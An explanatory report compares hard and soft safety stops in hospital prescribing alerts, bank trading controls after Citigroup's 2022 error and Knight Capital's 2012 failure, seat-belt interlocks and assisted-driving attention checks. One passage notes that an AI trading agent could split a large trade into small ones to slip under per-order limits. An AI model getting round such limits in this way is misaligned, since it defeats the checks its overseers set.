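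Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. They randomly assigned 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to the alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the interaction. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered both drugs together or ordered one for a patient already on the other. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways past it. The clinician could record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection, or could phone the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could override it, but doing so was deliberately inconvenient.

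The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure the new alert succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The trial did not compare the block with an on-screen warning that doctors could dismiss. The ten-minute limit favoured the block, because a pharmacist who phoned later could not affect the result.

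The block also delayed needed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of its planned seven months. Strom thought the clinicians had probably become distracted while prescribing and never phoned the pharmacist. A clinician who forgot to call would not have reordered within ten minutes either, so the lapse would have counted as a success on the main measure.

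The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that the control group would be at a disadvantage. According to HealthExec, the board then approved it on condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm and stop early if they found any.

If the clinicians in the alert group had abandoned only 13.5% of their orders, they would have abandoned about 26 instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 additional orders and delayed four treatments, or one delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many bleeds it prevented, which the counts of abandoned orders don't measure. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that patients who needed the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the combination.

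The two hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call. About 300 of their patients a year still receive both drugs, and Penn Medicine notes that the combination is sometimes warranted, for example in people with HIV.

### What other studies found

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Between 79% and 88% found improvements, depending on whether they measured clinicians' actions or outcomes. Benefits included fewer preventable blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and the hard stop worked better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients, both kinds worked about equally well.

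None of the studies compared how often patients were harmed under hard and soft stops. Only one direct comparison measured a result beyond the order itself, and it found that hard stops saved more money on duplicate laboratory tests. The review therefore provides much stronger evidence that hard stops change what doctors order than that they make patients safer.

It also found workarounds. Ten of the studies reported how users reacted, and three of those found poor acceptance. At one hospital, clinicians could not complete a note template without recording the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy, so some stopped using the template and the hospital gained no extra documentation. Researchers in another study suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the threshold for an alert. In a third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this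 left contradictory notes. False entries can do more damage than a dismissed warning, because other staff and alerts rely on the same record.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts of all kinds, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Only about ten measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Non-randomised studies, which provide weaker evidence, reported improved prescribing more often than randomised trials did (89% compared with 62%).

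Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a graded system in daily use at a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, they analysed 2.56 million prescriptions from 2024. The hospital's rule-based software flagged 123,914 of them at one of three levels.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
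|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 3,427 | 97% |

The differences are large, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random. If it reserved the mandatory level for the clearest errors, doctors might have corrected many of those after a milder warning. The study also counts every blocked prescription as a success, which assumes the rules were right. Still, a warning that required a reason stopped more than half of the prescriptions it flagged, and the hospital used its hard stop for less than 3% of all flags.

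### Making a hard stop usable

Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, and only where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Doctors have good reasons to combine warfarin with the antibiotic in some patients, but hardly any to prescribe isotretinoin during pregnancy. A rule with few legitimate exceptions produces few false stops. It also interrupts doctors less often, and one study Powers and colleagues reviewed attributed good acceptance to the rarity of its hard stops.

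Where exceptions exist, the override has to be fast and should not depend on a busy doctor's memory. The Philadelphia alert left the order blocked until the doctor phoned. At the Shanghai system's warning level, if a pharmacist is online, the software instead sends them the doctor's reasons, and the prescription goes ahead unless the pharmacist refuses it within 30 seconds. Pharmacists missed this deadline in about a fifth of the 1,384 cases sent to them. Doctors can overrule a refusal by documenting why, and they did so in 60 of 220 cases.

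Letting a prescription through after 30 seconds prevents a three-day delay, but it would be a poor default for isotretinoin in pregnancy. For such a drug, the software could keep the order blocked, page a pharmacist, and contact a senior doctor if nobody answered. The PAUSE Act had no fallback like this for when a moderator was slow to respond.

Hospitals also need to monitor hard stops for malfunctions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal patients that relied on old entries, such as depression, in a patient's problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. Another alert was meant for patients entering hospital but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. If either had been a hard stop, it would have needlessly blocked staff until someone corrected it.

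Monitoring can also show that a rule is too lax. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital revised the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew or changed about 85% of the flagged prescriptions, which suggests the old rule had missed a common error.

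### When the trigger is a prediction

Machine learning can generate alerts that no written rule would produce. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware, a system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, generated almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based software, and that its alerts were five times as relevant. At two Boston medical centres it produced 10,668 alerts, and the existing software would have missed 68% of them. Reviewers who checked a sample against patients' charts considered 79.7% clinically valid. These are case studies from health-care leaders, who are more likely to write about successes. Even so, this is a very good rate for a warning that doctors can dismiss. If the same alerts were hard stops, about one in five of the orders they blocked would be blocked without a valid reason.

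A model can also filter the alerts that written rules produce, for example by learning which ones each doctor tends to override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that the evidence so far shows only that such filters are feasible at single sites. The filters may also learn doctors' bad habits. In the allergy study, a filter that hid every alert about a life-threatening reaction would have correctly predicted the doctors' response 98.5% of the time, but it would also have hidden the roughly 120 alerts that doctors heeded.

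It is safer to train a filter on medical facts, such as whether the patient has tolerated the drug before. A prototype called HELIOT does this. According to the penicillin review, it was more accurate than ordinary rules, though only on synthetic patients.

The lessons from fixed rules apply only partly to systems that act on predictions. The order list shows whether a patient is taking both warfarin and the antibiotic, so the only question is whether the combination is justified. A prediction can flag a danger that doesn't exist, as when a chatbot's crisis detector flags a novelist. Developers of such systems can't list a few exact dangers in advance. They can instead limit blocking to the cases with the highest risk scores, but a learned detector may not perform in use as it did in tests.

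Expert override is also slower when the alert shows only a risk score, because the reviewer may have to read the whole chart, whereas a pharmacist can check two drug names in seconds. Outside hospitals, there may be no expert to call. Monitoring the harm caused by a hard stop transfers best to AI systems, because a randomised trial like the one in Philadelphia works regardless of what triggers the alert.

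### What American regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some decision-support software from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which software qualifies. To be excluded, a program must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and it must work with medical information such as patient data or trusted clinical references. CITI Program, a training provider, summarises the third criterion as supporting the clinician's decision without driving it. Finally, clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

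These criteria fit soft stops more easily than hard ones, because a doctor who can dismiss a warning still makes the decision. They also fit written rules better than a model whose reasons a doctor can't inspect. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, time-critical uses can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had said the 2022 version added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that FDA issued it without asking for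 public comment.

None of the four criteria covers whether the software helps patients. Strom suggested after his trial that this omission might be a mistake, since regulators check that drugs do more good than harm but do not require the same of health software.

A law can also limit what doctors prescribe and leave hospitals to choose the safeguard. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports interviews with hospital administrators and prescribers about one such state law. Some hospitals displayed information about the limits or asked doctors to confirm that they were complying. Others filled in a default number of days. One administrator said the alerts at their hospital prevented doctors from prescribing more than the limit.

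## Trading systems: Citigroup's 2022 error and the rules on blocking orders

Financial regulators require banks and brokers to have hard stops in their trading systems, meaning software that rejects dangerous orders before they reach an exchange. But regulators mostly let each firm decide what triggers a rejection, including how large an order must be.

A mistake at Citigroup's London business in 2022 tested this arrangement. Two British regulators investigated, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024) that traces the order almost minute by minute. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

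### How $58 million became $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup received a request to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. To hedge part of the bank's resulting exposure, a trader set out to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. A basket is a set of orders in many stocks that a firm places together. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the trade directly into the order system.

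The system accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the result was a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the size, but in a field whose price feed was down. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

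At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings reported hard blocks, which no individual trader could override, and the rest reported soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft block with one click, and chose the override without reading the list. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing price. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

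The orders then went to an algorithm that sells in small slices over the day, following each stock's usual pattern of trading. The FCA's figures show what happened to them:

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically during selling | 242 | $163bn |
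| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting it to show that the bank would gain from rising prices. Instead, it showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

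Slow selling limited the damage. In nearly fourteen minutes the bank sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm. Traders split orders into small pieces to get a fair average price, but here it also gave the trader time to find the error. A limit on speed can therefore work as a graded safeguard even before anybody notices a problem.

### Which limits would have stopped the order

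The hard blocks cancelled more than half of the basket by value but still let through over 3,000 times what the trader had intended to sell, mainly because they applied to each stock separately. The software cancelled any single-stock order that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so it passed. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the $2 billion limit.

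After the incident, Citigroup lowered the limit for each stock to $250 million. If this limit had applied on the day, the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks could have totalled at most $73 billion. It would therefore have stopped at least another $123 billion, though that might not have been enough to prevent disruption.

According to the FCA, either of two other hard blocks would have cancelled the entire order. One was a cap on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a cap since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never installed it in the system the London desk used. London had only a soft block at $100 million, which the trader overrode along with the others. The other hard block was a ban on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume. London applied this ban to orders sent straight to the market but not to those sent through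 the bank's algorithms. Citigroup added both blocks within two weeks.

The new cap could still let through a serious mistake. A basket of $3.9 billion would pass it, although that is 67 times the intended trade and more than twice what the bank actually sold. Selling such a basket in slices over a whole day would move prices much less than the sales of 2 May did, but a trader in a hurry could choose a faster method. A tighter cap would catch more errors but also interrupt more genuine large trades. These false stops do less harm than those in a hospital, where a patient may go days without a drug. A trader whose legitimate basket exceeds the cap can split it in two or ask for approval, usually losing a few minutes.

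A limit can also become too loose without anyone deciding that it should. As it sold shares, Citigroup's system suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the error, more than two years later. On the day of the error, the system suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more.

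### Warnings that reached the wrong people

The pop-up had the faults that cause alert fatigue in hospitals. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a Citigroup trader told the bank that the same pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority also reports that in August 2020 the bank's auditors found that nobody in its European business monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

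Other staff were responsible for catching what the blocks missed. Within six seconds of the basket's arrival, the trading system produced 284 alerts, each for an incoming order above $25 million. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave and had handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk did not escalate the alerts. While prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the market and searched the newswires for a cause. A separate monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

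Hard limits also depend on the people who set and maintain them. On another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed a maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, and the traders didn't know they needed approval, but a limit that traders can change themselves is in effect a soft stop.

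In 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks that it thought another system already performed. A software bug disabled others, including the check for duplicate orders. That May, the system sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock, more than a million in all, before staff cancelled the original order. An exchange noticed the problem first. The bank's monitors had received no alert because the disabled duplicate-order check also generated the alerts. Citigroup had tested its systems only one at a time. Testing the path of an order through all of them might have exposed such gaps.

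### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an automatic stop

Ten years earlier, the American broker Knight Capital lacked a hard stop where it needed one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update.

Knight was adding a new function to the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked for the omission. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter used to stop this function once it had bought or sold enough, but had not retested the function. The update reused the signal that had once activated the old function.

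When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders carrying that signal triggered the old code, which ran without its counter. Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short (sold without owning them).

Knight had several controls, but they checked orders before the faulty program received them, not as it sent them out. Senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the order system or shown on the monitoring screen. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that level would have prevented nearly all the loss, though it might also have halted ordinary trading, because the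 account collected positions from several sources.

The staff had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system. They tried to repair it while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too. A rule to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault would have prevented this mistake. The firm's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

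Both firms had warnings that people failed to act on. Citigroup's automatic blocks and suspensions stopped most of its mistaken orders, but Knight's faulty program could keep trading until somebody managed to switch it off.

### What the rules require and what they leave to firms

Knight was already subject to a rule that required automatic limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like errors because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders.

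The rule requires "appropriate" limits but gives no figures. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the SEC said it did not want a "one-size-fits-all" standard because a broker serving small investors faces different risks from one serving professional trading firms. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them, but the rule does not specify who inside the firm may raise a limit. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

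In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintended drafting error but still found the certificate defective. It also found that the firm's initial assessment had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. An annual review that only checks existing controls can miss that a necessary one is missing. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

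Examiners can challenge a firm's limits before an accident. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists unreasonable capital limits among the problems found at firms. It also advises firms to document why they adjust a limit and to make sure temporary changes revert. Citigroup's pandemic threshold in London is an example of a temporary change that did not revert.

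The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, also requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

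ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, explains that a firm may combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all orders at once. The guidance also mentions gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market, because even a justified stop can do harm. For example, a bank that cancels a hedge halfway through remains exposed to the risk it was trying to cover.

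Under RTS 6, firms choose their own limits on the price, value and number of orders before they deploy an algorithm. They must validate their systems every year and test them at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The volume test is useful for a stop because a system is likely to be overloaded when someone needs to halt it. Knight's monitoring screen, for example, lagged and gave inaccurate figures during the surge.

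The kill function can't reverse completed trades, and somebody has to realise that their firm is causing the problem before anyone can use it. At Citigroup that took eleven minutes after the pop-up appeared. An automatic limit on order size acts before the first sale, without anyone having to notice a problem, so the kill function is better as a backup than as the main control.

European exchanges provide another backup, outside the firm whose systems have failed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and technically cannot cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

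Limits on order value would work the same way for an AI trading agent. The software can calculate an order's exact value before sending it, whereas a chatbot's crisis detector has to estimate danger. Because an agent could split a large trade into many small ones, limits on a firm's total exposure matter as well as limits on single orders, though neither would stop a modest order for the wrong share.

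The argument for letting firms set these limits is that a figure suited to one desk would be useless or obstructive for another. But Citigroup chose badly for years while supervisors repeatedly criticised its controls. A regulator could let firms choose their own limits and still require them to justify those limits against their normal trade sizes. Citigroup would have struggled to justify a $2 billion limit on orders that averaged $166,000.

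### Halting the whole market

Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges fix these thresholds in advance with the SEC's approval, and no firm can trade through the halt. The thresholds are too high to stop errors like the two described here. Citigroup's sales coincided with a fall of about 4%, and Knight's trades affected only 154 stocks.

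A market-wide halt is meant to give traders time to find out what has happened and buyers time to return. The main objection is that a known threshold can hasten the fall. Investors who expect trading to halt when the market is down 7% have a reason to sell when it is down 5%, while they still can. If many do so, they push prices to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new system paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On two days in the system's first week, prices fell 5%, trading paused, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the system after four trading days. In March 2020, American markets hit their 7% threshold on four days but did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them.

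The wider gap between the American thresholds may have helped, because when trading resumed investors had less reason to fear that the market would soon close. But the two markets differed in many other ways, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen on those days without a halt. A firm's limit on its own orders is less likely to cause a rush to sell before it triggers, because other traders do not usually know where it is.

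## Cars that check the driver: from the seat-belt interlock to assisted driving

Trading limits apply to professionals whose employers install the software, but in 1973 the US government imposed a hard stop on ordinary drivers. Cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. The rule lasted a little over fourteen months before Congress banned it.

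The seat-belt interlock addressed a real problem. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cites an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 American road deaths in 1972. But in cars older than the 1972 model year, only about a fifth of occupants who had a lap belt used it, and one in twenty used the shoulder belt.

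According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), NHTSA would have preferred airbags, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. From 1972 it let carmakers choose between such restraints and a warning light with a buzzer, and nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it so it could not retract. When airbags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required the interlock as an interim measure.

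The interlock defeated both tricks by checking the order of events. A sensor in the seat detected a person, and a circuit then waited for them to buckle the belt or pull it out by more than four inches. If the belt was already out when they sat down, the starter motor would not turn. If someone unbuckled during the trip, a buzzer sounded but the engine kept running. It was sensible to block only the start, because a parked car endangers nobody, while a car that loses its engine in traffic might endanger people.

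NHTSA had tested the interlock only once, on rental cars. Renters wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. The trial therefore gave little reason to prefer the hard stop to the buzzer, and it suggested that some owners would disconnect the interlock.

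### How owners defeated the interlock

At first the interlock worked well. Westefeld and Phillips posted observers in 19 cities and found that 64% of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars were wearing both lap and shoulder belts in February 1974. By November the figure had fallen to 41%. In 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer, it stayed between 3% and 6% all year, so the season does not explain the fall.

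In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, a third said that somebody had disabled the interlock on their car, most often by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% left it connected but got round it by buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it to the door handle, or starting the engine without sitting on the seat. Most had worked out the method themselves.

Many drivers had practical complaints. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable, and drivers who reported the most discomfort wore belts less than half as often as those who reported the least. About a fifth of drivers had experienced a malfunction, usually a car that would not start even with the belt fastened. Half of them had never had the fault fixed, so roughly one 1974 car in ten had an interlock with a known defect. German factory workers tampered with machine guards for similar reasons. A more comfortable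 belt and a more reliable sensor would probably have reduced circumvention more than a tougher interlock.

Even so, belt use was higher in cars with interlocks. In the last two months of 1974, 51% of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars and 16% in cars from before 1972. This comparison is fairer than the one for lap and shoulder belts together, because the 1974 models also had a new one-piece belt that made it hard to wear the lap part alone. A separate study by Leon Robertson, which the Transportation Research Board describes, found a wider gap at 138 sites, with belt use at 59% among drivers of 1974 cars and 28% among drivers of 1973 cars.

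In the interviews, 59% of drivers viewed the interlock unfavourably and 36% favourably. By then, the House of Representatives had voted "overwhelmingly" for a bill by Louis Wyman of New Hampshire to ban the requirement, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974). Mother Jones (1977) quotes Wyman's amendment, which barred federal safety standards from requiring a belt interlock on any vehicle. NHTSA deleted the requirement on 29 October 1974. It explained in a letter that carmakers could still install interlocks, but that doing so no longer counted towards compliance. No NHTSA regulation stopped dealers or owners from disconnecting the interlocks already on the road.

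A later survey reported by Automotive Fleet found that drivers wore belts in 29.2% of 1974 models, 24.2% of 1975 models and 21.1% of 1976 models. The interlock left few drivers with a lasting habit of wearing belts, although it had at least some effect on belt use in the cars that once had it.

Congress also removed the continuous buzzer. A light and a chime, each lasting four to eight seconds, replaced it. According to the Transportation Research Board, nobody seems to have had evidence for that duration, and a test with 818 rental cars found no benefit. Drivers wore both belts in 13.1% of cars with the new chime and 12.8% of cars with no reminder. The same research suggested that a better reminder would be a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, with a circuit that checked the order of events. But the backlash against the hard stop restricted soft stops for 38 years, because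 until 2012 the law did not let NHTSA require an audible warning of more than eight seconds.

### Reminders that do not give up

Carmakers remained free to fit longer warnings, and eventually most did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared these warnings with modern interlocks. Kidd and Singer (2019), in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, lent cars to 49 people who did not always wear a seat belt and had recently received a ticket for not wearing one. Each person drove for a week with each of two systems. The researchers combined the results with those of 32 similar drivers from an earlier study.

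| System | Change in belt use |
|---|---|
| Three seven-second chimes (Chevrolet) | Baseline |
| Chime lasting about 90 seconds (BMW) | +30% |
| Chime until the driver buckles up (Subaru) | +34% |
| Interlock that limits speed to 15 mph | +33% |
| Interlock on the gear shift | +16%, not statistically significant |

The researchers had expected the interlocks to work better than the chimes. But many part-time belt users just forget to buckle up, and a persistent chime is enough to remind them. People who strongly object to belts can buckle the belt and sit on it, and more participants circumvented the speed limiter than the chimes. The groups were small, with 16 people trying the speed limiter, so the study can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. It does show that a persistent soft stop can achieve about as much as a hard stop in the group that regulators most need to reach.

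The speed limiter also created a danger of its own, because a false detection could slow the car suddenly, while a false chime would only annoy the driver. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) reports that two participants described sudden slowdowns when the car registered groceries or other objects as an unbelted passenger. Another two felt that a sudden slowdown had nearly caused a crash.

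People's tolerance for interlocks has grown since 1974, though it depends on the kind. In an earlier IIHS study, about 80% of participants found the gear-shift interlock acceptable, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, but only 32% favoured one that blocked the ignition. In another study, people rated interlocks no less acceptable than reminders after short test drives. Kidd and Singer's trial is the better guide to what owners would tolerate because its participants used the systems for a week, and they preferred the reminders.

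IIHS began publishing ratings of seat-belt reminders in 2022. A good rating requires, among other things, an audible warning of at least 90 seconds for the front seats. In the first year, 17% of the models tested earned one. IIHS (2024) reported that 62% of the 2024 models it had tested by October 2024 did so, and the share for the 2025 model year was nearly 70%, according to Motor1's *This Startling Statistic Is Why Seatbelt Reminders Have Gotten So Annoying*. Many of the improvements required only small software changes, which helps explain why they came so quickly.

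Regulation has taken much longer. Two safety groups petitioned for rear-seat reminders in 2007, and in 2012 Congress ordered NHTSA to start work on a rule, which appeared in January 2025. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a chime to sound for at least 30 seconds when someone starts the car while a front-seat occupant is unbelted. Once the car reaches about 6 mph, the chime must continue until the person buckles up. For the rear seats, the car must show the driver which or how many belts are in use and sound a warning if someone unbuckles during the trip.

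Carmakers were to comply with the seat-belt reminder rule in 2026 for the front seats and 2027 for the rear. Their trade association objected that validating new software on one model takes two to three years, while the rule left 15 months for all models. In April 2026, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved both dates to 1 September 2028. Until then, the legal minimum is a chime that lasts a few seconds, for the driver only.

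NHTSA expects the rule to save 22 lives a year in the front seats and 26 to 39 in the rear. The IIHS estimate for persistent front-seat reminders is much higher, up to 1,489 lives. IIHS assumed that every vehicle on the road would change from a brief chime to a persistent one, whereas the rule applies to new cars, and about 93% of 2022 models already had an audible warning of at least 90 seconds. Carmakers had therefore already achieved much of the front-seat benefit voluntarily. A mandate can add more in the rear, where only 47% of those models had any reminder.

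The events of 1974 still affect the legal test for a safety standard, which requires NHTSA to consider whether the public will accept it. The agency's 2025 rule cites a 1979 appeals court decision that no safety system can be sure of meeting its purpose without public cooperation. The agency describes the best seat-belt reminder as noticeable enough to make people buckle up but not so intrusive that they disable it.

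### Supervising a car that steers itself

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise steer, brake and accelerate, but a human must watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. The car therefore has to detect whether the driver is paying attention, which is harder than detecting whether a seat belt is fastened.

One method uses a sensor to measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel exerts small forces that the sensor can detect. But it may miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and a weight clipped to the rim may produce the same reading as a hand. The sensor also can't detect whether the driver is reading a phone. A camera aimed at the driver's face can, because it tracks the direction of the head and eyes, but a driver can look straight at the road while thinking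 about something else.

When the system detects inattention, it usually begins with a message on the dashboard, then adds a sound, a vibration or a brief tug of the brakes. If the driver still does not respond, the better designs keep steering while they slow the car to a halt and turn on the hazard lights. Switching off the assistance at once would be a hard stop for the software, but it would hand a moving car to a driver it has found to be inattentive. Slowing the car to a halt is more like the controlled stop of an industrial robot than a cut in its power. It still leaves the car standing in a lane of traffic, which is a worse problem for driverless cars.

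If a driver ignores repeated warnings, the car then locks them out of the assistance for the rest of the trip or for some days. This lockout is inconvenient but leaves the car fully usable, so it is far less drastic than the 1974 interlock. It also gives drivers a reason to respond to the early warnings.

### The Autopilot recall

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. It concluded that the controls on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept that analysis, but in December 2023 it agreed to recall about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States.

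When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported that it had reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for five seconds or more before the impact. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

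That combination matters because a weak attention check does less harm if the assistance works only on mapped motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians. Restricting where the system operates is a hard limit that can be enforced based on the car's location, without judging the driver's state of mind. Tesla's update did not impose such a restriction.

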